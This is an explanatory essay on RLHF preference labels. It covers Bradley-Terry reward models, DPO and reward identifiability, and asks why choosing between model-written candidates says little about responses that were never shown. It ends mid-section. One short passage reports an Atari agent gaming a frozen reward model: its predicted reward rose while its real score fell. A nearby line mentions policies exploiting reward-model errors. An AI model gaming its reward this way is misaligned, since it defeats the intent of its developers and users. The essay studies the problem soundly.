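# What human preference labels reveal when every candidate response comes from a model

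## How preference labels are collected and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between responses. Developers use it because nobody knows how to write a formula that scores text for helpfulness or tact, but most people can read two answers and pick the one they like better. Each recorded choice or ranking is a preference label, the person who makes it is a labeler, and the responses shown to the labeler for one prompt are the candidate set. Models usually write all of the candidates, in which case the labeler can't choose a response that no model wrote, and it is not obvious how much these choices reveal about what people want.

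### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a religious woman types "I'm struggling with a loss" to an AI assistant. She would like comfort from her faith, perhaps a psalm or help with a prayer. The assistant offers two responses. Response A is warm, tells her that grief has no set timetable, and encourages her to lean on friends. Response B explains how grief tends to unfold and recommends a counsellor. Both are secular. She prefers A and clicks on it.

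The case is invented, but the set-up is common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and they continued with whichever was more helpful and honest. For a separate dataset on harmful behaviour, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse response. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest marking and ignored the strength of the rest, so the remaining mild preferences counted as much as strong ones. The marking would not have helped the grieving woman much, since it measures how far A beats B, not how far A falls short of what she wanted. Single labels are also noisy, since Anthropic's own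 researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The developer then fits a reward model, typically a language model adapted to output one number, the score r, for any response to any prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a labeler picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

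If A currently has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance of choosing A is about 69%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model, over many thousands of labels, to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The woman's click slightly raises r(A) and lowers r(B). Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so the formula does not determine how good either response is in absolute terms. It can predict choices well, though. When Bai and colleagues fitted reward models to helpfulness labels alone, the predicted percentages closely matched the observed ones, at least for responses like those in the training comparisons, although the match was worse at high scores.

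The last step trains the policy, which is the language model itself seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake, this can drive the policy towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

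total reward = r − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the policy and the starting model have the same distribution over responses, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses the starting model would rarely write. The penalty can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward. They suspected it was unnecessary.

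In this last step, the policy writes new responses to prompts, and every score is predicted from the existing labels rather than given by a labeler. Bai and colleagues ran it on 137,000 prompts from the labelled conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe it as updating the policy through a loss on pairs. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy. Solving for the score r(y) gives λ · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference,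 so the developer can replace the scores with these log ratios and train the policy directly on the labels. In the example, training raises the probability of A relative to B from its starting value.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest way to get two candidate responses is to sample one model twice. A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called the temperature controls how random each choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so two samples come out nearly the same. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, until at some point the text stops making sense. The two samples are independent whatever the temperature, so the second isn't chosen to differ from the first. If 98% of a model's responses to the grief prompt were secular (again an invented figure),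 both samples would be secular about 96% of the time.

Bai and colleagues collected their first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from a single model with 52 billion parameters. For another 52,000, they usually sampled 16 responses from a model and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model trained on the first batch. New labelers therefore saw an unusual response only if it scored well based on the earlier labels. The final 22,000 included responses from snapshots, copies of the policy saved at different stages of training, which they updated about once a week. They ran several snapshots at once partly to preserve some of the variety that RLHF tends to reduce.

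Other developers mix models on purpose. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, describes pairs in which a weaker model wrote the good response and a stronger model wrote the bad one, for instance because the developers had given the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. Otherwise, the good and bad responses would have been too easy for the reward model to tell apart.

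Preference labels also come from public comparison sites, where anyone can type a prompt and vote between two anonymous models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The French government has run its own, compar:IA, since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that it offered 104 models as of 7 February 2026 and had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors need no account and are not paid. They see two responses side by side, can continue the conversation, and learn which models wrote the responses only after giving feedback. The team ranks the models on a public leaderboard by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and the reactions to single messages. It releases the data openly, although responses from proprietary models and some open ones may not be used for training. Termignon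 and colleagues warn that the rankings depend on who visits and what they ask, and schools and universities use the site heavily.

A pool of 104 models sounds like a lot of variety, but each voter still compares two responses at a time. If most of the pool would answer a grieving person in a secular way, then most likely both of those two will. (Among research datasets, PRISM also draws on many models, and Community Alignment deliberately varied the candidates.)

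### Why people seldom write the candidates

Comparing responses is easier than writing them. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this among the core intuitions for why preference data works so well. Few labelers could write a good reply to a grieving stranger in a couple of minutes, but most could tell a kind reply from a clumsy one.

Using a model to write the candidate responses also saves money and time. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and he expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. That price covers only choosing between responses. Paying people to write two candidates for every prompt as well would cost more and slow delivery, whereas a model can produce both in seconds.

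The more important reason is relevance to the model being trained. Preference data is on-policy when the candidates are sampled from that model. Lambert says the term is now usually used more loosely, to include samples from closely related models. Models differ in how they write, and a reward model needs to score the policy's kind of writing accurately. Lambert also says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. Bai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for it. Nearly all of their comparisons were between samples from 52-billion-parameter models, and training was less stable when they used the resulting reward models to train much smaller policies. They attributed this to the small models' text being unlike anything in the comparisons. But even policies more than fifty times smaller improved, so on-policy data can't be strictly necessary.

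Developers still use human writing earlier in the process, when they fine-tune a raw model on example answers, and a few preference datasets have included human reference summaries among the candidates. For the comparisons themselves, model samples are the sensible choice if the aim is to make a model better at what it already does, because the labels then apply to the kind of text the policy will write thousands of times. The case for using only model samples is weaker when people want a response that the policy almost never writes, because labelers are then unlikely to see it.

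### Human labels beside AI judges and rubrics

NVIDIA's recent recipes use human preference labels to train a judge model, which then makes most of the comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before it scores them. The developers trained it on HelpSteer3 (about 40,000 human-labelled pairs), part of Arena's public votes and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses such a judge to compare every pair of responses that the policy samples for a prompt. With 16 samples, the number that *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives for one stage of its reinforcement learning, there would be 120 pairs per prompt, too many for people to label during training.

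The other main alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a response. Shan and Shao describe how the reward can be a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check can determine whether a response is right. They compared the two by having Claude Opus 4.6 produce work on 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, which practising lawyers judged with rubrics and by pairwise choice. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15) and took less than half the time.

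This is decent evidence that human comparisons are not obsolete, but it only concerns ranking. The responses all came from one model, and the researchers had built in their order by prompting. The test did not cover whether the lawyers would have wanted something else altogether. A rubric has a small advantage here, because its author can include a criterion that no candidate meets, such as "offers comfort within the person's own faith". Responses A and B would both score zero on it, which would leave their ranking unchanged but record the shortfall. The author does have to think of the criterion first, and Yang and colleagues note that rubrics can miss qualities nobody anticipated.

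The leading developers have not made public how much they still rely on human choices. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, mentions workers who help through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning among its training material, along with some user feedback from thumbs buttons. Neither document gives the share of preference data that comes from humans. The stated aim of training has also changed. In 2022 Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, whereas Anthropic (2026) describes the post-training of its newest models as aiming at the values in a constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave. Replacing human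 judges with an AI judge leaves the same limitation, because the AI can also only rank the responses it is given.

The only label the developer has from the woman who wrote about her loss is that she preferred A to B. Someone with no religious wishes, who found A exactly right, would have given the same label. Training on it will make responses like A more common, and people may well keep preferring them to responses like B. The policy may eventually write a response that includes a prayer, and the reward model will score it, as it does any text, even though no labeler has ever compared such a response with another. What, if anything, do the labels establish about what that score should be?

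## What a choice says about responses that were never shown

The labels on A and B alone provide no evidence about how a response containing a prayer should score. They are equally consistent with that response being the best or the worst answer the woman could have received. Any justification for its score has to come from labels on other prompts, from pretraining (the language model's initial training on a huge body of text), or from an assumption.

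### From a click to what people want

It is easy to slide from the woman's click to a conclusion about people in general. There are four separate claims along the way:

1. The labeler chose A over B.
2. The labeler prefers A to B.
3. A is what the labeler wants.
4. People in general want responses like A.

The dataset records only which response the annotator chose. Inferring her preference from that choice requires assuming that she didn't misread a response, guess, or misunderstand the instructions, and a single label can't confirm this. Random slips matter little across many labels, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for people picking the lower-scoring response some of the time. Consistent errors are worse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier research in which readers judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.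 If annotators pick assertive answers for that reason, the reward model learns to favour assertiveness even though the annotators wanted accuracy.

Concluding that she wanted A, not just that she preferred it, requires a different assumption, that the candidates included what she wanted or something close to it. Her choice can't confirm this, because she would pick the best candidate whether it was perfect or barely tolerable. Chen and colleagues looked for evidence beyond the choice in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as creativity and factuality. They then held several conversations, each of which began with up to four models answering the same prompt, and scored every answer from 1 to 100.

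If PRISM scores revealed what people wanted, participants who cared most about a quality such as creativity should have rewarded it the most. They did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on the quality they prioritised, but not responses that did better on a text-based measure of it. Length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey never asked about, predicted scores at least as well as the text-based measures did. Chen and colleagues consider several explanations, including limited self-knowledge and poor measures. The candidate responses may also have contributed, because participants could reward a quality only if the responses they saw differed in it. Whatever the explanation, a high score in PRISM is an unreliable guide to what the person would have asked for.

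The last step, generalizing from the labelers to other people, requires that the labelers resemble everyone else. PRISM gives this some support. Information about the individual participant improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the pooled participants improved them by 1.11. But participants differed in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, and half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate anyone's tastes well. The small gain may reflect these short histories more than similarity between people.

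It is also unclear what "like A" means. A is warm, secular, and full of advice about friends, and the click doesn't show which of these mattered. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) describes one way to infer the reasons. The researchers took 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and, for each pair of responses, had a language model list preferences that could explain the person's choice, such as a liking for concise answers. These reasons may well be plausible, but the language model works from the same two responses that the voter saw, so for the grief prompt it would probably suggest that she likes warmth and would have no reason to suggest that she wanted a psalm.

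### Three rewards that fit the same labels

Suppose that only two features of a response matter, clarity (c) and religious comfort (s), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Response A has c = 0.9 and s = 0. Response B has c = 0.4 and s = 0. Response C, which nobody shows the woman, has c = 0.8 and s = 1, so it is slightly less clear than A but includes a psalm. Here are three rewards that she might have, with the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for each:

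| Reward | A | B | C | Rank of C | Chance of A over B | Chance of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4c | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | second | 88% | 40% |
| 4c + 3s | 3.6 | 1.6 | 6.2 | first | 88% | 93% |
| 4c − 3s | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | last | 88% | 3% |

The difference between A and B is 2 in every row, and σ(2) is 0.88. A million labels on A and B would estimate the 88% very precisely but give no information about the last column. All three rewards are plausible. The first could belong to someone who doesn't mind whether they get a psalm, the second to the woman in the example, and the third to someone who would resent a psalm they didn't ask for.

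A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The weight on clarity is identified here, at least if the Bradley–Terry model is right, because A and B differ in clarity by 0.5 and their scores differ by 2. The weight on religious comfort isn't identified, because A and B don't differ in it. In general, if a reward is a weighted sum of features, the chance of choosing A depends on each weight multiplied by the difference between A and B in that feature, so if the difference is always zero, any weight fits the choices equally well.

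The same is true when the shared value isn't zero. If A and B had both quoted the same psalm, we still couldn't tell from the labels whether she liked it. It also doesn't help if religious responses are common in the dataset as a whole. If half of the prompts come with two equally religious responses and the other half with two secular ones, no labeler ever chooses between more religion and less. Only variation within each candidate set helps, and how much of it real datasets contain is an empirical question.

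*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. The labels on A and B can't measure a preference for religious comfort, so its absence from the results is not evidence that annotators lack it.

Preference labels also can't separate the effects of two features that always vary together. If the clearer response were always the warmer one too, the labels would identify only the combined effect of clarity and warmth. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes this problem, known as underspecification, in models that answer questions about images. The researchers deliberately trained three models that relied on different visual clues but gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data. Checking more answers of the same kind would not have shown which model used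 the intended clues.

The weight that the labels leave open matters once a developer trains a policy. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time, and the KL penalty coefficient is 1. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty would write C about 2.4% of the time under the first reward, 33% under the second and 0.1% under the third. Each policy would be optimal for its reward model, and all three reward models would have the same accuracy on the labels. DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same problem. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of A and B relative to their starting values, so C could become more or less common without changing how well the policy fits the labels.

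### What unlimited labels would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after infinite data of various kinds. It studies agents that act in a sequence of steps, called a trajectory, and collect a reward at each step. For every kind of data, it describes which changes to the true reward would leave the data the same, then determines whether those changes would affect the reward's intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same behaviour, as would be true in the example for a policy that could only ever write A or B.

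Comparisons determine the reward exactly for everything that can happen if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and compare every possible piece of behaviour with every other, including single steps with doing nothing at all. If people only compare complete trajectories from the beginning, their choices leave the reward a little less constrained. Moving reward between steps doesn't affect these choices as long as every trajectory's total changes by the same amount, and neither does changing the reward for steps that the agent could never reach.

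Perfectly reliable labelers would reveal less than labelers who sometimes make mistakes. If someone always picked A over B, we would learn that A is better but not by how much, whereas if they picked A 88% of the time, we could infer a gap of 2 points. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real people are unlikely to follow the formula that closely, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than the calculation implies.

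The bigger problem for the grief example is that it doesn't meet the condition that people compare every response with every other. C is a possible response, but it never appears in a comparison, so the labels restrict its score no more than they would restrict the reward for an impossible event. Skalse and colleagues also consider learning a reward in one environment and using it in another. They note that if the agent can reach very different states in the two, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Reinforcement learning can create a milder version of this problem when the policy starts writing responses unlike any the labelers saw.

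### Coverage with a limited number of labels

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves results for finite data in a setting closer to language models. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights are the same for every prompt. For each comparison, let x be the list of differences between the two responses' features. Averaging x·xᵀ over all n comparisons gives a matrix Σ, which records the directions in which the candidates differed and by how much.

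Their first result is that the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, provided one measures the error through Σ:

error = √((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)), where ŵ is the fitted and w the true list of weights

With only A and B, every x is (0.5, 0), so Σ has 0.25 in the entry for clarity and zeros everywhere else. Σ multiplies any error in the fitted weight on religious comfort by zero, so the guarantee holds however wrong that weight is.

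A second result concerns the policy that a developer derives from the fitted weights. Its guarantee includes a factor for coverage, which is how far the candidates include the kinds of response whose value one wants to learn:

coverage factor = ‖(Σ + εI)^(−1/2) (φ(best response) − φ(reference response))‖

Here φ lists a response's features, and ε is a small positive number that makes the calculation possible when Σ contains zeros. A larger factor means worse coverage. With A as the reference and ε set to 0.0001, the factor is about 1 if B is the best response but about 100 if C is, and the factor for C grows without limit as ε shrinks. A larger ε reduces this factor but increases another part of the bound. For C, the bound therefore never falls below a fixed constant, however many times people compare A with B.

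However, a response doesn't need to appear in the data to be well covered. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses and two features that matter. The first feature is bad (weight −1) and the second is slightly good (weight 0.1). Response 1 has both features, response 2 has only the first, response 3 has neither, and response 4, the best, has only the second. Almost every comparison is between responses 1 and 2, one is between responses 2 and 3, and none includes response 4. We can still infer from the labels how response 4 compares with response 3, because those two differ only in the second feature, as do responses 1 and 2.

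In the same example, only the single comparison between responses 2 and 3 provides information about the first feature, and there is about a 27% chance that the labeler picks the worse response. If that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least a full point of reward. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many labels people add on responses 1 and 2. Those two responses differ by only 0.1 points, so each label is close to a coin toss, but with enough labels the reward model's predicted percentage comes very close to the observed one. The reward model can therefore fit the training comparisons closely and still lead to a bad policy.

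*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports something similar in Atari games. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward the agent received from the frozen model rose during training, while its actual game score fell sharply.

Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism solves their four-response problem. The developer replaces the fitted score with the lowest score that is still plausible given the data, which marks down poorly covered responses. They see the usual practice of keeping the policy close to its starting point as a rough version of this. Pessimism is sensible if the developer is worried that the policy will exploit mistakes in the reward model. But the woman would keep getting A indefinitely, because C would be marked down for being poorly covered. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that developers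 could collect more useful labels by looking for pairs whose difference the existing data covers badly, such as A and C for this woman.

### What other prompts and pretraining add

A fair objection is that a reward model starts as a language model, not as two numbers, c and s. It already has a good deal of information about grief and religion, and it learns from labels on thousands of other prompts. This is the best reason to think C's score might be about right.

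Labels on other prompts can help determine C's score. For example, someone might ask for help with a church eulogy, and a labeler might choose between a version with scripture and one without. These two versions differ in religious comfort, so the labels identify a weight on it. If that weight also applies to the grief prompt, it determines C's score. Zhu and colleagues assume this when they use one set of weights for all prompts, and Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest that data from several environments could reduce ambiguity.

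But the person writing a eulogy for a church has asked for religion, while the woman who typed "I'm struggling with a loss" hasn't mentioned it. A weight of 3 for the first prompt could easily be −3 for many people who type the second. Labels from other prompts are evidence about C if someone has checked that the preference carries over; otherwise, that is an assumption. Checking would require some labels on prompts like hers with responses like C, though probably not very many. The theory is also weaker when the reward isn't a simple weighted sum, because Zhu and colleagues' error bound then includes a term that doesn't vanish even with infinite data.

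Pretraining text is a different kind of source. It includes a great deal that people have written about what comforted them after a death, and some of it may be better evidence about bereaved believers than a few thousand crowdworker labels. But what a reward model inherits from pretraining varies with the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom".

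They then trained their own pairs of reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and stabilised about a third of the way through. With another dataset, narrowing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even 100,000 did not close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. These were small models, and one-word answers are very different from a conversation about grief. Still, the labels can't be the source of a difference in scores between models trained on the same labels.

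This experiment also counts in favour of preference labels, because adding more of them brought the models closer together. Labels can correct a leaning from pretraining when the candidates differ in the relevant respect, but there is no reason to expect them to correct a leaning about religious comfort if the candidates never differ on it.

The starting models can even come from the same company. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to produce 25 reward models. One of their datasets was half of the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the middle of three model sizes, their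 average accuracy was 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues next had the reward models pick the best of 16 new responses. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which was best more than half the time. Some disagreements are probably unimportant, since several of the 16 may have been about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs gave the winning responses significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them. When the researchers trained a policy to write summaries, the reward models' rankings diverged further as training continued. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that reward modelling under this kind of shift is "underspecified by the preference annotations".

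A developer could test whether the score for C depends on the starting language model by building reward models on several different ones and comparing their scores. Large disagreements would show that it does. Agreement would be more reassuring but not conclusive, because models can share a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models, for example by averaging their scores, helped, but assistants tuned for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. So pretraining gives the developer a prediction about C, possibly a good one, which becomes evidence about the labelers once someone has compared similar predictions with labelers' actual choices.

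### Assuming that people could have chosen something else

The inference from a choice can also go wrong if one is mistaken about the options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive, flashy packet and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts in it. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. If the robot assumes that the shopper considered both, it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

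They tested how much damage such mistakes do in four small simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A robot had to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, with penalties for crossing lava and for taking longer. A simulated human demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and the robot used it to infer the weights on lava and time. The researchers ran the inference twice, once with the human's real set of paths and once with a mistaken one. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on the mistaken inference rather than the correct one. There were 24 trials for each kind of mistake:

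| Could the human choose the best path of all? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the human's paths | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds paths the human didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds paths the human didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the human's set and the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain, as long as the human would demonstrate the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is exactly zero, though a particular mistake can still cause a loss.

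The last row is by far the worst, with regret as high as 24.7 in one trial. In one such example, the human has two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumes that she could have taken shorter paths with less lava, and it doesn't know about the even worse path she rejected. Her choice therefore looks like the worst one available, and the robot infers that she wants long walks through lava when she wants the opposite.

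These results all come from simulated people in toy worlds, and Freedman and colleagues call their random selection of choice sets unrealistic. Pairwise labelling also avoids the original form of the mistake because, as they point out, the choice set is just the two options being compared, and the developer knows both. The Bradley–Terry model uses that knowledge correctly.

Someone who reads "chosen" as "desired" makes a similar error. Saying that the woman wanted A treats her click as if she could have picked any response, including C. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the rewards 4c, 4c + 3s and 4c − 3s are equally likely. With the correct candidate set, A and B, her choice has a probability of 88% under all three rewards, so the analyst should still consider them equally likely. If the analyst wrongly includes C, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives each option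 a probability in proportion to e^score. (This assumes, questionably, that adding C leaves the odds between A and B unchanged.) The probability that she picks A becomes 55% under 4c, 7% under 4c + 3s and 86% under 4c − 3s. The analyst would then be 58% confident in 4c − 3s, which implies that she dislikes religious comfort, and would give her actual reward, 4c + 3s, a probability of 5%.

Training can build in the same mistake even if no one states it. Before reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned their helpfulness policy to imitate the preferred responses in the preference data. This is a reasonable way to get a decent starting policy, but it raises A's probability relative to all other text, whereas the labeler only compared A with B. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that feedback is only as informative as the process that elicited it, especially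 when developers treat choices as the true distribution of preferences. In the woman's case, that process never offered a response with a psalm, and training the policy to imitate A could make such a response even rarer.

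## Choosing the least bad response

Even for the two responses the woman saw, we can't tell from her choice whether either was good enough. She may have found A comforting, or just less irritating than B.

### The missing zero point

Because the Bradley–Terry prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, scores of 3 for A and 1 for B give the same 88% chance of choosing A as scores of −3 and −5. For any constant k:

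σ((r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

We can't use the labels to find the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, because both pairs of scores fit the labels equally well. If we drew that line at zero, A and B would both pass with the first pair and both fail with the second.

More varied candidates could identify the weight on a feature such as religious comfort, which A and B leave open, but they would not solve this problem. Even if labelers compared every possible response with every other, we could add a constant such as 6 to all the scores without changing any prediction. Skalse and colleagues show that complete comparisons determine the reward exactly, but only if they include comparisons with doing nothing, which has a reward of zero. The constant can also differ between prompts, because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, so a reply to the grief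 prompt with a score of 3 is not necessarily more acceptable than a recipe with a score of 1.

Before comparing several reward models, Bai and colleagues added an offset to each model's scores so that all the models had the same average on the test data. When they tested for gender bias, they looked only at differences between scores, because the scores themselves are "not directly meaningful".

For reinforcement learning, the missing constant is harmless. Adding k to every score for a prompt raises the reward of every response equally, so the best policy stays the same. The constant matters for decisions that aren't about ranking, such as whether an assistant should show its best response or pass the conversation to a person, and whether the developer should look for better responses to similar prompts.

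### Letting labelers reject everything

Economists who model shoppers usually include an outside option, which is to buy nothing. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to preference labels by letting the labeler reject every candidate.

The labeler sees responses y₁ to y_J. Each option, including rejection, has a utility for her that consists of a fixed part and random noise, and she picks the option with the highest utility. Let u(yᵢ) be the fixed part for response i and C the fixed part for rejecting everything. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that also leads to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options), the chance that she picks response i is

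P(i) = e^(u(yᵢ)) / (e^C + e^(u(y₁)) + … + e^(u(y_J)))

There is still a free constant here, since adding 6 to C and to every u changes nothing. Rho and Lee remove it by measuring each response against rejection. They define R(yᵢ) = u(yᵢ) − C, which fixes the score of rejection at exactly zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^C then gives

P(i) = e^(R(yᵢ)) / (1 + e^(R(y₁)) + … + e^(R(y_J)))

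P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(y₁)) + … + e^(R(y_J)))

The two have the same denominator, so P(i)/P(reject) is e^(R(yᵢ)), and

R(yᵢ) = ln(P(i) / P(reject))

The reward is now the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything, which enough choices would determine. If R is positive, labelers who saw only that response would accept it more often than not. For the two pairs of scores from before, the model predicts:

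| Scores of A and B | Picks A | Picks B | Rejects both | A's share among those who pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 88% |
| −3 and −5 | 4.7% | 0.6% | 94.6% | 88% |

An ordinary pairwise label records only the last column. If labelers also had an outside option, a few dozen labels would be plenty to tell the two rows apart.

Rho and Lee interpret C as a rejection threshold that varies with the prompt, reasoning that people will be stricter about a factual question than a creative one. They don't estimate C separately, so R measures only how far a response is above or below the threshold. The model also treats the noise for each response as independent, which is doubtful when responses are nearly identical. The predicted rejection rate is 95% with one response at R = −3, but 56% with sixteen copies of it. Rho and Lee consider the assumption an acceptable approximation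 in their setting and say that correlated options would need a richer model.

Their method also requires developers to keep the natural proportion of rejections in the data. Suppose labelers reject both responses half the time, and a developer removes enough of these records that they make up only a tenth of the data. Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias implies that every score would rise by about 2.2, so a response with a true reward of −2 would look acceptable. They recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the policy needs work, such as more fine-tuning on high-quality examples.

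### A small test with simulated labelers

Rho and Lee tested the approach on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. They fine-tuned a model with 270 million parameters to write positive reviews, gave it the openings of negative ones, and sampled two continuations for each. The classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and rejection had a score of 0. The researchers added random noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest result as the simulated labeler's choice. They then trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

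The experiment used best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A winner counted as a false acceptance if the reward model scored it above zero but the classifier scored it below zero. False acceptances rose from 104 with a single sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the winners improved.

Every extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad response. Suppose the policy never writes an acceptable response to a prompt, and the reward model wrongly scores one bad response in twenty above zero. The chance of accepting a bad response is 5% with one sample and 81% with 32. Extra samples can help on easier prompts, where a good response is likely to appear and score highest.

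Rho and Lee's solution is to raise the acceptance threshold as the number of samples grows. In their best-performing version, the system generated 16 responses and accepted the best one only if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it generated another 16 and required a score above 0.748. If nothing passed, it could decline to answer. False acceptances fell 70%, from 210 to 63.

However, the system now accepted only 65.7% of the winners that really were acceptable, down from 95.4%. These unnecessary rejections may be a good trade-off for a medical chatbot, but they would be annoying for most other purposes.

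The reduction came partly from the higher bar, not just the outside option. When Rho and Lee used the same two rounds with a bar of zero, there were 225 false acceptances, slightly more than with ordinary best-of-32 sampling. They didn't compare their reward model with one trained on ordinary pairwise labels and given a hand-picked bar, so we can't tell how much the rejections contributed. The simulated labelers had the same threshold for every prompt, so the claim about varying thresholds is untested. The error rate is also unclear, because Rho and Lee report using 1,000 prompts but their detailed counts add up to 2,000, so 210 false acceptances could be 21% or about 10%. The mathematics of the outside option is sound, but these results are weak evidence about how well it would work with people.

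### What datasets do with rejections

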